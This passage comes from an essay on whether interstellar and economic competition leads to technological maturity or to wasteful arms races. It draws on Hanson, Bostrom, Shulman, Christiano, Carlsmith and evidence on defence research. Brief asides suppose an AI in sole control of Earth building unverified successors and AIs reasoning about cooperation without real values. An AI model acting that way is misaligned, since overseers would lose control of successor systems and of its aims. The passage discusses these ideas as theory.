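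The completion conjecture concerns capabilities, not their use, so unused stars don't contradict it. But colonists at the front would have little use for most of what they knew how to do. If they had to rediscover it all, competition would give them a reason to recover whatever made seeds faster or tougher, or colonies quicker to grow, and much less reason to recover the rest.

In the 2008 essay, Hanson argues that the region behind the front need not stay empty, because a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists behind. They could develop their own oases and then spread to deserted ones nearby, and the region would be full again fairly soon. Selection works only weakly against leaving people behind, so he thinks their behaviour would depend on unpredictable details. This limits the importance of the original result, since nearly all the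 settled volume would eventually lie far behind the front. Hanson had already named slower waves of colonists with different preferences as perhaps the most serious omission from his 1998 analysis.

The title *Burning the Cosmic Commons* also suggests that the race would destroy most of the universe's resources, but neither work estimates what share it would use up. Close to the speed of light, small increases in speed take much more energy. Increasing a seed's speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy and saves only nine years on a journey of 1,000 light-years. Nine years could decide who gets an oasis if two rivals launch at nearly the same time, but otherwise the extra energy makes very little difference. The model also doesn't show that everyone at the front would be locust-like, caring only about expanding and consuming resources as fast as possible,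 since people with other aims might also choose to travel fast.

### Launching at every galaxy directly

Selection can transform the colonists only if they make many stops. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that colonists may not need to stop many times. In their scenario, a civilization dismantles Mercury over about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. It uses the energy to launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-replicating machine and the rockets it needs to slow down.

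The energy required is surprisingly small. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send two fusion-powered probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. If each copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launch would take about 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. After arriving, the machines would build another swarm of collectors and launch probes at nearly every star in their new galaxy.

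At the extreme, only two steps would separate the original civilization from its most distant colony. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that colonists would have little opportunity to evolve towards rapid expansion above all else, and that a central authority could control the project more easily. Hanson had ruled out this scenario by assuming that nobody could build a seed that could travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in one voyage.

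The disagreement depends largely on what happens to probes in flight. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that, at 99% of the speed of light, about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies within range. But survival falls exponentially with the amount of dust in the way, just as it falls with distance in Hanson's example, so ten times as much dangerous dust would raise that number to 31 to the tenth power, or roughly 800 trillion. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design, and accept that ten times as many large dust particles would make it difficult to get beyond our local group of galaxies. Colonists might then have to travel in shorter hops, which would bring back many of the generations on which Hanson's argument depends.

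Even if direct launches work, they remove only the repeated selection during the journey, and several groups could still race to launch first. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe travelling at 99% of light speed would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away about 240 million years before one travelling at 80%. One round of competition could therefore decide who settled most of the universe, though it would select only among the groups and designs that existed at the start. There would be no race if a single government controlled every launch.

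Armstrong and Sandberg also describe how civilizations might expand without wanting to. Each might be happy to leave the universe empty but worry that another would take it and use the resources against them. Because launching first takes so few resources, each could launch as a precaution. This is the security dilemma again, and it can arise without a long series of generations, provided the civilizations already have the technology.

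### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, applied the idea of an expanding front to the whole universe. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands steadily in all directions, visibly changes the regions it controls, and remains in them unless another grabby civilization replaces it. Their reason for expecting such civilizations is again selection. Species, cultures and organizations have tended to spread into empty territory when they could, and which ones spread mostly doesn't depend on the motives of individuals.

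The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. Advanced life probably had to complete several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. With six steps, the middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. Some stars last about 2,000 times longer than the Sun, so unless their planets are uninhabitable, most advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby civilizations will have filled the universe by then, so a species like ours could only have arisen early.

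The 1998 model derives the speed of the front from the resources and risks that travel involves. Hanson and colleagues instead estimate it from astronomers' failure to see any alien civilizations. Suppose a civilization starts expanding a billion light-years away. If it moves at 10% of the speed of light, we could see it for nine billion years before its colonists reach us. If it moves at 90%, we would have only about 110 million years. Seeing none therefore suggests that grabby civilizations, if there are any, expand very fast. Hanson and colleagues estimate that they expand at more than half the speed of light and already control 40–50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

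Such speeds would require very advanced technology, but they wouldn't show that competition had produced it, because a civilization under firm central control could expand just as fast by launching probes directly at distant galaxies.

The estimate also depends on colonized regions looking different from uncolonized ones. In 1998, Hanson argued from the same empty sky that colonists might already have passed through and left little trace. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts much of the grabby model but raises a related objection, that industry run by machines could spread without producing anything as conspicuous as a galaxy whose starlight has been captured. If so, the lack of a visible front is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility. They say that astronomers could look for faint circular borders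 in the sky, but that the lack of visible aliens would no longer indicate how fast they move.

We can also learn very little from the model about what happens to a typical civilization. Hanson and colleagues assume that only one in *R* becomes grabby, and they leave *R* open. With their middle estimate of six steps, *R* would have to be more than 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilization had ever existed in our galaxy. Whatever *R* is, the few that expanded would eventually occupy most of the universe, so almost all of the space could belong to fast-moving civilizations with mature technology even if nearly every civilization had stopped much earlier.

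## Would competition eliminate everything except expansion?

The civilizations that end up with most of the universe could have started with almost any goal, but it is less clear that they would still have it after a long contest. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes two futures in which technology keeps advancing while most of what people value in life disappears. He uses them to weaken what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has made things better so far and will therefore continue to do so. He doesn't predict that either future will happen.

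### Mindless work and joyless work

Both scenarios involve uploads, which are human minds run as software from detailed brain scans. An upload could copy itself almost instantly. If a population of uploads doubled every week, it would be about 4.5 quadrillion times larger after a year, and no economy could grow that fast. Expanding into space at the speed of light wouldn't help for long, because doubling the time spent expanding would multiply the settled volume by only eight. Income per upload would fall until few could afford to make more copies, and small differences in efficiency would then decide which uploads survived.

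In the scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads save money by hiring modules to do parts of their thinking. An upload stops doing arithmetic because a specialized module does it more cheaply. Later it hires a module to choose its words, and another to run its personal life. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy might consist of modules trading with one another, with no conscious beings left to want anything. This would be the extreme case of technology that nobody wants.

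Modules might work well only in bundles about as complex as a human mind, for example if a language module and a mathematics module had to fit each other closely. Something like people would then survive. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect this, because the human design may be best only for brains made of neurons.

In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Humour, music and games helped our ancestors to survive or to impress one another, but they may not help uploads. Bostrom is sceptical of the hope that future minds will still need to show off, as a peacock does with its tail, partly because uploads don't need to attract mates. They could also hire an auditor to inspect their minds directly instead of relying on display. And some displays are pure waste, like the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying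 their own wealth.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) returns to the question of whether such workers would suffer or enjoy themselves. The reading guide *Superintelligence 18* lists some considerations, including that selection would probably favour people who like working and that software can't get injured. So constant work might not be miserable, but it would still leave out most of what Bostrom thinks gives life meaning.

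Bostrom calls people who keep their consciousness and hobbies eudaemonic agents. He says that being "outcompeted" could mean that they lose their resources and die out, or that they survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the total shrinks towards zero, like the slower society in the earlier growth example. He would call the second outcome a disaster too, because their rivals would take all the unclaimed resources that eudaemonic agents could have used for something worthwhile.

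He also doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep their property forever, but he gives one reason why even a general war might not wipe them out. Unlike plants competing for the same soil, uploads can form alliances. If uploads could also prove that they would never break a promise, a coalition that needed more members might offer eudaemonic agents permanent protection, and that coalition might win.

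### Expand first, enjoy later

Fun is a handicap in Bostrom's scenarios because it uses up time and resources during the contest. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, replied that people could put it off. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast, because they could race at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies and only then start creating happy lives.

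The only unavoidable disadvantage is having to store the plan. A probe that can cross space and copy itself needs software, star charts and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to build happy worlds at the end might add a billionth to that, or the probes might just carry an order to obey later messages. Because engines, shielding and construction machinery might weigh far more than the memory, Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow the probes by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make a much bigger difference.

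The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years, and the race would end before this handicap mattered. In an infinite universe without that limit, even this handicap would eventually be fatal. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead, and they would have surrounded their rivals long before then.

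Shulman also thinks the instruction would survive copying. Computers can compare several copies of a file and correct any errors, which makes lasting changes many orders of magnitude rarer than genetic mutations.

His argument doesn't rule out waste. Locusts who had fallen behind the front might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up. The Eudaimonians would also burn resources wherever they expected to gain more than they used. But there would be less left to win as the universe filled up, so the Eudaimonians could stop well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last places they reached. If the two civilizations split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result would be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

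Hanson, whose model of a colonization race had raised the problem, agreed in a comment that the plan could work but said it would require "a lot of foresight and self-control." Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe differs from finding a patient human. That is true, but people would still have to design the probes. Another commenter asked why anyone would bother, since happy lives in distant galaxies would not benefit them personally. Shulman answered that launching probes would take a huge collective effort, and that few people would rally around a project that did nothing but spread. Probes that did something useful later could send home information or help with defence.

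The same commenter doubted that the instruction would be safe from mutation, since any variant at the front that dropped it and did noticeably better would take over. Defence is another difficulty, because if colonies need all their resources to hold their territory, they can never turn to supporting happy lives. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would protect them. He conceded that insecurity might ruin very long-term plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years until a colder universe lets computers use less of it, but a threatened colony could at least use its resources quickly.

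The figure of a trillionth is only a guess, and a lot depends on it. If carrying out the plan slowed the probes by 1%, the Eudaimonians would be 100 million light-years behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, and the Locusts would have most of the distant galaxies.

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between who does the work, whose values direct it, and whom it is for, which helps explain the disagreement between Bostrom and Shulman. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and it is for the children. Bostrom's hobbyists lose because they insist on doing the work themselves. If they owned unconscious modules that did it for them, they could be as inefficient as they liked in their spare time, but only if they kept control of the modules and the modules' earnings.

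If Shulman is right, competition would push civilizations toward similar technology, as advanced as the race required, without changing their goals. The Eudaimonians would need engines as good as the Locusts' and would have the same reasons to improve them.

### Does selection favour selfishness?

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to competition in general. Anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, would want to survive, gather resources and defend them. Even someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy people would compete for resources first, because otherwise a rival could take over the universe.

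Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has seemed to favour selfishness. Animals don't plan far ahead, so the ones that gathered resources and multiplied were mostly those with a direct drive to do so. Parents also can't copy their values into their children, just as a charity's founder can't copy theirs into the staff who will run it a century later. Christiano thinks selection would favour patience instead if agents could plan properly and pass on their values exactly.

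Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and earn the same return, but one spends more, so her fortune grows by 1% a year while the other's grows by 4%. After a century the patient investor is about 19 times richer, whether she is saving for a hospital or a palace.

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, finds this plausible but expects it to matter less. Far-sighted altruists might survive, but so would corporations, armies and rich egoists, many of whom also plan carefully. Someone who expected to live for billions of years could care about the distant future for selfish reasons. Tomasik also suspects that much present-day altruism rests on emotions that are by-products of evolution and that selection could still remove. His best guess is that altruists will remain a minority, about as common as they are among today's elites, partly because he distrusts theoretical arguments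 for dramatic change.

A commenter on Christiano's essay asked whether such agents would outlast rivals that planned badly and whose values drifted. Christiano replied that a rival that couldn't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. This is a large exception, because patience only helps agents that survive long enough to benefit from it. The commenter then raised a more practical problem, which was that the agents with stable values that people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs.

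### Losing a race and losing to locusts

Christiano later named the assumption behind these arguments after a proof about certain board games. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) discusses whether people could similarly copy whatever an AI with different goals did to gain influence. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Christiano cites Jessica Taylor's argument that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so humans should keep 99%.

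Carlsmith thinks writers often mix up two ways in which competition could destroy what people value. The first is a negative-sum contest, in which everyone does worse than they would under some available agreement, so everyone has a reason to want that agreement. The second is a failure of strategy stealing, in which some rival has an advantage that people with good values can't copy, or can't copy without giving up what they wanted to protect. Those people then lose even if the contest wastes nothing. His main example of such a rival is one with locust-like values.

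An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Two civilizations, one that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips, compete for 100 galaxies. Each gets 50 if they travel equally fast. Either can travel faster by burning part of each galaxy it reaches. If only one does this, it gets 70 and the other gets 30.

Suppose burning uses up 20% of each galaxy. A civilization that burns alone has 56 galaxies' worth of material left, more than the 50 it would have if neither burned, so each is tempted to burn. If both burn, each has only 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both would gain from an enforceable agreement not to burn anything. If burning uses up 50% instead, a civilization that burns alone has only 35 left, so neither burns.

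If the rival is a locust instead of a paperclip maker, it burns in either case because it likes burning, and it gains nothing from an agreement to stop. If burning uses up 20%, the other civilization should burn too, since that leaves it with 40 galaxies instead of 30. But if burning uses up 50%, it would be left with only 25, so it does better to go slowly and keep its 30 galaxies intact while the locust takes 70. The civilization knows how to go faster, but it would lose more than it gained by doing so. In this example, copying the locust is worthwhile only if burning uses up less than 40%.

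This works only if the locust likes consumption itself. If it cared only about how many galaxies it took, the other civilization could offer it five extra ones in exchange for burning nothing. In the 20% case, that would leave the locust with 55 galaxies instead of 50 and the other side with 45 galaxies' worth of material instead of 40. Carlsmith admits he is cheating slightly by picking the one thing everybody else would agree not to do and imagining a rival who wants it for its own sake. Still, he thinks competition could push values in that direction, because those who come to value power in itself may gain an edge over those who treat it as a means.

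Carlsmith lists other ways in which strategy stealing could fail:

- A rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when good people are not.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, so that using it would defeat the purpose.
- Good people may have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans.
- Those who don't care what their successors value can save the expense of making sure.
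- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
- Less cautious or reflective agents may act sooner, even when their haste is a mistake by their own standards.

Scruples or having something fragile to protect could also put a bad competitor, such as a tyrant, at a disadvantage. Carlsmith agrees, and adds that there may be no single ranking of competitors, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. But the success of liberal societies over the past century doesn't reassure him, because he considers it a small sample of the possible political strategies.

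How much the locusts could take also depends on whether defence takes few resources. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that it does at about 80%, and concluded that ignoring locusts altogether might mean losing about a fifth of the future's value. The commenter mainly worried that the most efficient structures in space might be too big to dodge an attack.

Carlsmith's distinction shows that not every loss of value comes from a failure to agree, although multipolar traps are often read that way and Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* can give that impression. The clothing manufacturers and house-hunting parents described earlier would all welcome a rule that bound everyone, but a locust wouldn't, and rivals who held back to set it a good example would just give it more territory. Schmookler's aggressive tribe is a milder case, since it wants the land and gets it. Competition of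 this kind doesn't fit the claim that technology advances even though nobody wants it to, because somebody does want the result.

### Did competition create what people value?

Hanson thinks the fear of competition is excessive. In *Earth a status report*, he points out that competition has governed life for four billion years, including creatures with brains for at least half a billion. He judges that those creatures' lives were worth living on average, so competition has not come close to destroying all value. Tomasik blames Darwinian competition for all the world's suffering. They agree about what competition did but disagree about how good animals' lives are, and it's hard to see how measurement could settle that.

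*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, by the AI researcher Beren (2026), gives a mechanism for the optimistic view. Plankton compete fiercely in nearly uniform water, yet there are a great many species. One reason is that energy spent on one ability isn't available for others. A second is that when a species becomes very common, others gain by specializing against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

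In Beren's account, human values came from the same kind of competition. People who were kind and loyal could form groups, and groups beat loners. Anger discouraged cheating, and curiosity helped people learn. Alexander thinks spare resources protect human values for a while, whereas Beren thinks they mostly let values drift at random, usually for the worse.

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) illustrates how sharing can be an advantage. Four equally capable foragers depend on luck. Two of them share whatever they find and two don't. A big haul is worth little to someone who is already full, but it can save someone who found nothing, so the two who share survive bad luck and the other two starve. Vallstrom also applies diminishing returns to space. A civilization might gain so little from additional galaxies that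 it wouldn't bother to colonize them, which could explain why astronomers see no aliens. Even if this is true of most civilizations, the few that do keep expanding would still end up with most of the galaxies.

It's also unclear whether competition would produce the same values again. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the LessWrong version of Beren's talk, argued that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Cooperation can take forms that few people would welcome. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that selection among uploads would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

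Hanson is less cheerful in *The past and future of good and evil*, and argues that the strongest selection has come from the harsh parts of life in which creatures break norms. Predators developed bigger brains than their prey. He thinks human foragers became clever largely by pretending to work for the whole group while plotting with their allies.

Beren accepts that cooperation evolves only when the parties have roughly equal power, can gain from each other, and deal with each other repeatedly and remember it. They also need to be unable to work everything out in advance. In Beren's view, a rule like "don't steal" is a shortcut for people who can't calculate exactly when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could do the calculation every time might still cooperate, but it would have no values in the ordinary sense. AIs that could read each other's minds or merge would also have little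 need for trust.

So better technology could remove several of the conditions that produced human values. The requirement of equal power matters even now. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep helping one another because it benefits them, but he isn't sure anyone will care about those with nothing to offer in return.

### Could values escape from competition?

Shulman's argument requires values to stay fixed while everything else competes, whereas Beren's requires competition to keep shaping them. If values became fixed, the mix that existed at that moment would last, including any bad values. But if competition kept shaping them, a fanatical paperclip maker would have as much trouble keeping its goal as the Eudaimonians would.

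Values last only if each generation passes them on. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a lineage's values change for good each time it redesigns its probes. After two redesigns, 98% of lineages would still have their original values. After 100, 37% would, and after 1,000, about 0.004%. If the chance were one in a million, 99.9% would still have them after 1,000 redesigns. Launching probes directly to other galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg proposed, would therefore help preserve values as well as limit selection.

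Accurate copying is not enough to keep minds from changing. Bostrom points out that they also change by learning, adding new abilities and combining in unexpected ways. He thinks preventing this completely might require a static society in which nobody could experiment.

Checking successors also takes time, which a civilization with rivals may not have. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* cites Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even an AI in sole control of Earth might fear competition from aliens. It might then rush to build more powerful successors without being able to verify that they shared its goals. Beren notes that a civilization could exchange only a few thoughts with a probe in a galaxy billions of light-years away. If it expected the probe's values to diverge, it might decide not to send one.

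The danger to values may be greatest while technology is still improving. If a civilization tried to protect its values by no longer redesigning its probes, it would fall behind rivals that kept improving theirs. Once nobody could build a better probe, a civilization could keep the same design forever without falling behind.

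## Is the outcome technological perfection or an arms race?

Competition might drive civilizations to the point where nobody can build a better probe, or it might leave them with advanced weapons and little else. In an arms race, each side improves its capabilities mainly because the others do. An agent that seeks technological perfection, in Bostrom's sense, improves them for its own purposes and stops when the next improvement isn't worth the resources it would take. Capability rises either way, so we couldn't tell from a chart of progress which process produced it. However, the two outcomes differ on four tests.

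| Test | Technological perfection | Arms race |
|---|---|---|
| **Breadth** | Whatever serves the agent's goals | Whatever helps to win |
| **Efficiency** | Effort yields something the agent values | Much of the effort cancels out |
| **Endpoint** | The agent stops when it has enough | Rivals stop when nobody can profit from a lead |
| **Survival** | The pursuit need not threaten the agent | Rivals may destroy one another first |

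An arms race could be extremely wasteful and still reach technological maturity, because maturity depends only on what people can do. It could not do so if it advanced just a few technologies, stalled early or killed everyone.

### How much of the effort cancels out?

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model of wasteful competition in 1980, with lobbyists in mind. Suppose *n* equal rivals want a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning is its share of everything they spend. A rival that spends *x* while the others spend *S* between them can expect to gain

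*Vx*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending adds about *VS*/(*x* + *S*)² to its expected winnings and costs 1, so it should keep spending until the two are equal. Because the rivals are identical, *S* = (*n* − 1)*x*. The condition then becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1, so each rival spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² and all of them together spend

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

For a prize worth 100, this gives:

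| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two rivals waste half the prize, like the evenly matched kings in Hoffman's model, and ten waste 90%. The waste also depends on how much a small lead in spending improves the chance of winning. Two rivals use up the whole prize if that chance depends on the square of spending, but only a quarter of it if the chance depends on the square root.

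These are shares of the prize, and most of what the rivals own is not at stake in any given year. States spent about 2.5% of the world's output on their armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

A wasteful contest can still produce more technology than a peaceful world that spends little on research. Suppose a world government with 100 units to spend would put 10 into research, while ten equal rivals sharing the same budget would spend 90 on their contest, including 30 on research. If the rivals copied one another's discoveries, capability would probably rise faster in their world. But if they kept everything secret and all worked on the same problems, each would learn only what 3 units of research would teach it, and the government would be well ahead. So how much a race advances technology depends heavily on how widely its discoveries spread.

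### Does military research spread?

Economists have tried to measure this for defence research, but governments may fund industries that are already doing well, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, dealt with this problem by using predicted changes in defence research, since defence budgets often change for military or political reasons. They studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, private firms increased their own research by 5% to 6%. If the government was funding $100 million of research and firms $300 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead firms to spend another $15–18 million. Research also rose in the same industry in other countries, and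 the extra private research raised productivity.

This is good evidence that military money leads to more than weapons. But the measured effect is mostly within an industry, such as aerospace, whether in one country or across several. Bostrom's completion conjecture requires discoveries to spread much more widely, until progress becomes easy even in neglected fields.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked for effects on the whole American economy and found much smaller ones from defence research. They studied the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War and picked out large changes that were not responses to economic conditions. An increase in non-defence funding that raised the government's stock of research by 1% eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. They estimated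 the return on non-defence research at 140% to 210%. They found little evidence that defence research produced any lasting gain in productivity within 15 years.

They suggest some reasons for the difference. Much military research is classified, and a larger share of defence money goes to developing and improving particular products, whereas non-defence increases put relatively more into basic research. Private firms increase their own research after defence funding rises, but this later reverses. Both studies could be right if military money stimulates research in nearby firms without doing much for the rest of the economy. Or the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. The defence estimates are imprecise, and Fieldhouse and Mertens don't rule this out.

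Rivalry also drove some of the research they class as non-defence. Most of the extra non-defence money went to NASA, whose budget grew in the 1960s because the United States wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. A race for prestige, which the winner wants everyone to watch, may spread knowledge better than a race for weapons.

Secrecy does not always hold a discovery back for long. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it, twenty years before GCHQ revealed Cocks's work. We would expect this if the completion conjecture is true. But nobody can list the discoveries that remain secret, so such cases may make secrecy look less harmful than it is.

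### Can there be too much competition?

Among firms, stronger competition does not always mean more innovation. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared the patents of about 300 British firms between 1973 and 1994 with how competitive their industries were, as measured by profit margins. Innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition and lower at both extremes, a pattern economists call an inverted U.

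Their explanation depends on how evenly matched the firms are. Two firms with equally good technology make little money while they compete closely, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that is far behind has to catch up first, and would earn little after doing so if competition is fierce. More competition therefore encourages close rivals to innovate but discourages laggards, and the most competitive industries tend to have more laggards.

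Other researchers have had mixed results, so the inverted U is a plausible pattern but not a general rule. Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found evidence that competition from Chinese imports increased patenting by European firms, but David Autor and colleagues found that it reduced patenting by American manufacturers.

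It does agree with Hoffman's finding that war improved weapons most where rulers were well matched. But the comparison between firms and states may not hold for laggards. A firm that can't keep up may close, and its owners can invest in something else. A country can't move away from its neighbours, so it may keep trying to catch up even when the reward is small, as Japan did in the 19th century.

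### Discoveries that win nothing

Some important capabilities have little value in a contest. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues (2002) counted 1,393 new drugs that companies brought to market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which killed millions of people, most of whom could not pay much for treatment. Drug companies were competing hard for other customers throughout this period.

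Neglected fields sometimes benefit by accident. In 1967, China began a secret military project to find new malaria drugs because the disease was disabling North Vietnamese soldiers. The project led to artemisinin, now the basis of the standard treatment for the most dangerous form of malaria. Merck found a treatment for river blindness by testing a drug it had developed for livestock. These cases support Bostrom's claim that people can reach a neglected capability by an indirect route. They don't show that people will reach every neglected capability that way, and patients may wait a very long time.

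Rivals could have reason to avoid some capabilities. Suppose scientists could find a safe way to make people content with much less. A society alone in the world might value this more than any machine, but a society with dangerous neighbours would worry about becoming too content to defend itself. It might fund the research only as a weapon against its enemies.

Competition can also favour the wrong design. Suppose two designs improve as more people use them. Design A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 for each earlier user, while design B starts at 8 and gains 0.3. The first person picks A, which makes A slightly better for the second person, who also picks it, and so on. By the hundred-and-first user, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 38 if everyone had chosen it from the start. The economist Brian Arthur, who studied models of this kind in the 1980s, called the result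 lock-in. A planner who knew all the numbers would start with B. The first ten users would be worse off than with A, the eleventh would be equally well off, and after 21 users the group's total gains would have matched its losses.

An arms race may have caused a real case of lock-in. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines in the 1950s, partly because they were compact. Manufacturers then built larger ones for power stations, and by the time other designs were ready, they had far more experience with light water. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light water might not have been the best design for generating electricity. Such claims are hard to prove, because nobody knows how good the neglected design would have become. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, for example, found little good evidence for the popular story that the QWERTY keyboard beat a better layout.

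Biological evolution favours only what works now, so it can't get worse for a while to reach something better later. People can look ahead and accept a temporary loss, but a competitor with no resources to spare may not survive even 20 bad years. Severe competition can therefore make people almost as short-sighted as evolution. Having several rivals still helps, since they may choose different designs and learn from each other's results.

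Bostrom allows that history could fork into paths that lead to quite different technological systems. This fits the completion conjecture as long as the paths eventually provide the same capabilities, or people can go back and try the other one. Lock-in is a serious problem for the conjecture only if going back never becomes practical.

### Running to stay in the same place

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen noticed that within a group of similar organisms, fossil lineages that had already lasted a long time seemed about as likely to die out in the next million years as new ones. If species were steadily adapting to a fixed environment, the old lineages should have been safer. He proposed that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are adapting too. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that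 she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. Later researchers found that young groups often do die out more easily, so the pattern is less regular than Van Valen thought.

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs developed the idea in a 1979 paper on arms races in nature. Foxes and rabbits may both become faster over many generations while foxes catch the same share of rabbits as before. A modern fox would presumably have little trouble catching the rabbits of a million years ago. This matters for the argument from competition because effort that is wasted from the competitors' point of view can still raise absolute capability.

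The two sides do not always face equal pressure. Dawkins and Krebs pointed out that a rabbit runs for its life but a fox runs only for its dinner, so a slow rabbit loses more than a slow fox does. They called this the life–dinner principle. A state defending its independence may similarly try harder than a neighbour that only wants a little more land, and it may stay ahead as long as it does.

A race of this kind can stop before it reaches a physical limit. Speed requires muscle and food that a rabbit could have used to raise young, so at some point extra speed is no longer worth having. Some trees come much closer to a limit. In a forest, a tree grows tall mainly because the others would otherwise shade it. If every tree were half the height, they would all get about as much light and need much less wood. The tallest known redwood is about 116 metres high, and George Koch and colleagues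 (2004) estimated that trees cannot grow beyond 122 to 130 metres because of the difficulty of lifting water to the top. Competition has taken redwoods most of the way to that limit, but most kinds of tree stop far below it.

Human rivals can also abandon a race before reaching its limit. In 1976, an American SR-71 spy plane set the speed record for a jet aircraft, about 3,530 km/h, and nobody has officially beaten it. Many newer fighters are slower than those of the 1970s because designers prioritized stealth, sensors and missiles.

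Close to a technological limit, an arms race can make rivals pursue small improvements that a contented society would ignore, provided these affect who wins. Suppose an improvement costs 5 and is worth only 1 to a society with no rivals, so that society doesn't make it. If the improvement also raises a society's chance of winning a contest worth 100 from 50% to 60%, it is worth 11. Once the rival makes the same improvement, the chances return to 50% and each side is 4 worse off than before.

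An arms race leads toward technological maturity only while research is the cheapest way to gain an advantage. Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI may make research much cheaper for a time, but if discoveries keep getting harder, two rivals may eventually find it cheaper to build more ships than to invent better ones. They would still be in an arms race, and just as afraid of each other, but no longer moving toward technological maturity.

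Something a little like this happened during the Cold War. In its early years, the Department of Defense and NASA accounted for most of the US government's research spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute much of the later decline in research funding to cuts Congress made after the Moon landing and after the country had deployed nuclear weapons on bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. The rivalry with the Soviet Union lasted about another twenty years, but each side had enough weapons to deter the other, and research continued at a smaller share of the economy.

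### Would the race last long enough?

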